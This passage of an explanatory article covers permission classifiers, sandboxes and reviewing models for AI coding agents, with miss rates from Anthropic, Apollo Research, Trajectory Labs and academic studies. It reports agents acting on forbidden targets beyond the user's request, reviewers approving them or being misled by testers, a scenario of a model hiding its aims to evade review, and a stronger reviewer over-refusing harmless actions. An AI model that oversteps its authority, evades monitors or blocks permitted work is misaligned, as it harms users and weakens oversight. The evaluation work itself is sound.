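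In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. The classifier could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

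Anthropic said that 17% was a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The tester study suggests that few people review that carefully, at least after the first few dozen prompts.

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

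These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the systems flag each kind. Suppose they flag one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, giving auto mode the higher rate. Users also choose their own mode, and their choice probably varies with the type of work. The figures are encouraging but don't establish that auto mode causes less harm.

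Attempts to defeat the classifier led to some improvement. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project and where data was going. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

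In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so there were few left for the classifier to block.

### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher miss rate. In April, the researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks that involved deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services or deleting stored files. Each task had a fixed set of permitted targets close to forbidden ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to deal with "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when some jobs in that range belong to someone else.

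The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected a forbidden target. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%. The classifier did not check 51 of the allowed actions, because they were file edits inside the project folder. It checked the other 91 forbidden actions and missed 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked 32% of the permitted actions it checked.

The exemption for edits therefore explains only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Some of those edits may matter less outside the test. The simulated system kept its list of stored files in the project folder, so when the agent couldn't find the usual deletion command, it edited the list instead. In most companies, editing a local file wouldn't delete anything from a remote server. But Ji and colleagues point out that some projects keep settings for live systems in local files, and there the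 exemption could be dangerous.

The choice of cases probably matters more. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so each was wrong enough for a person to notice. Ji and colleagues wrote their requests to leave the boundary unclear. They say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable, and that theirs shouldn't be taken as an estimate for ordinary use. They also tested only one model and used another to label the actions, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

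A later study helps explain the misses. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Their reviewing models approved between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result, such as a rule that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

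Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent's permission covered. They had the same reviewing models judge the same actions again.

| | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
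|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence works much like an allowlist entry for a single task, except that a model interprets it. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the sentences were always correct and complete because they came from the test's answer key, and real users will leave things out.

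Using a more capable model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. In Codex and Qwen Code, stronger models missed at least as many forbidden actions as weaker ones. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage and the program treats a refusal as a block. False denials on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

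Unclear instructions don't fully excuse the misses. Anthropic says the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and that a vague request to clean up branches doesn't authorise a mass deletion. If the classifier had applied this consistently, it would have blocked many of the ambiguous actions and left the user to clarify. The user knows whose files they meant, and no reviewing model has that information. A user who reads the prompt can therefore make a better decision in these cases, though they may need to see who owns each file as well as the command.

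A reviewer can also miss violations of clear limits when tool results are hidden from it. A command to cancel a job may contain only its number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a separate set-up, Yang and colleagues tested ten versions of a reviewer. With the limits stated, the reviewers missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations when tool results were hidden and 4% when they were included. Their test didn't include attackers who plant text in those results, so it doesn't show that Claude Code should stop hiding them.

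### Running the action in a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can affect, so neither a person nor a model has to judge what the user meant. Anthropic explains that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could read private keys and send them out, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system to get around the network limit.

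Many commands can then run without a prompt. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox's limits don't depend on anyone's judgement, so they stay equally strict however many commands run.

A sandbox doesn't check whether the user wants an action it permits. An agent can delete a week of unsaved work in the project folder without leaving the sandbox. A sandbox also can't contain actions meant to affect something outside it, such as sending an email, making a payment or updating a live website. Someone has to open the boundary for these actions, which may be impossible to undo. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

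OpenAI combines a sandbox with a reviewing model. In Codex's Auto-review mode, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain, most actions run inside the sandbox without a check. When the agent needs to go outside it, a separate model considers the request. Their example from OpenAI's internal use has 10,000 actions:

| | Actions |
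|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing model | 720 |
| Approved by that model | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. On synthetic tests, the reviewing model caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of three kinds. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead the reviewing model, and that a model deliberately hiding its aims could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox without making a request.

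Claude Code now has a similar combination for network access. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default, according to Anthropic. The agent proposes an allowlist of the sites a command needs, and the classifier, a separate model, reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox software opens those sites for that command only.

### A probability in place of a guarantee

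Compared with a strict allowlist, a reviewing model mainly reduces false denials. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and an allowlist covers 95% of the harmless ones. The allowlist would refuse about 500 harmless actions, while the classifier, at Anthropic's March rates, would refuse about 40. The classifier would also let through one or two of the dangerous actions, while the allowlist would stop any that did not match an entry. A person who reviewed every unlisted action would face about 510 prompts and, at the testers' average rate, catch one of the 10 dangerous actions. These rates come from different tests, so the example shows only the rough size of the trade-off.

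The user also has less to maintain, because a reviewing model can approve a harmless command that nobody has listed, even one from a new tool. But companies still have to tell Claude Code's classifier which code repositories, storage and domains they trust, or it may keep blocking routine work, according to Anthropic. Anthropic does much of the rest of the maintenance. It has repeatedly added categories of dangerous action to the classifier's default rules, and someone there has to notice each new danger before a rule can describe it.

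In exchange, users give up certainty about individual actions. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewing model three times on the same 24 forbidden actions, with the same requests, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An allowlist would have given the same answer every time. A user who knows exactly what the agent must never do can still set a firm limit with a deny rule. Anthropic recommends this over telling the agent "don't push", because the reviewing model rereads the conversation for such instructions at each check, and they can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

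The miss rate also matters more for some actions than others. An agent can redo a harmless command after a false denial, and a person can often restore a file from version control, but a deleted production database may be gone for good. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code's ask rules allow this in auto mode by sending chosen commands to the user. Because the testers' attention faded so quickly, these rules will probably work best when they cover only a few commands.
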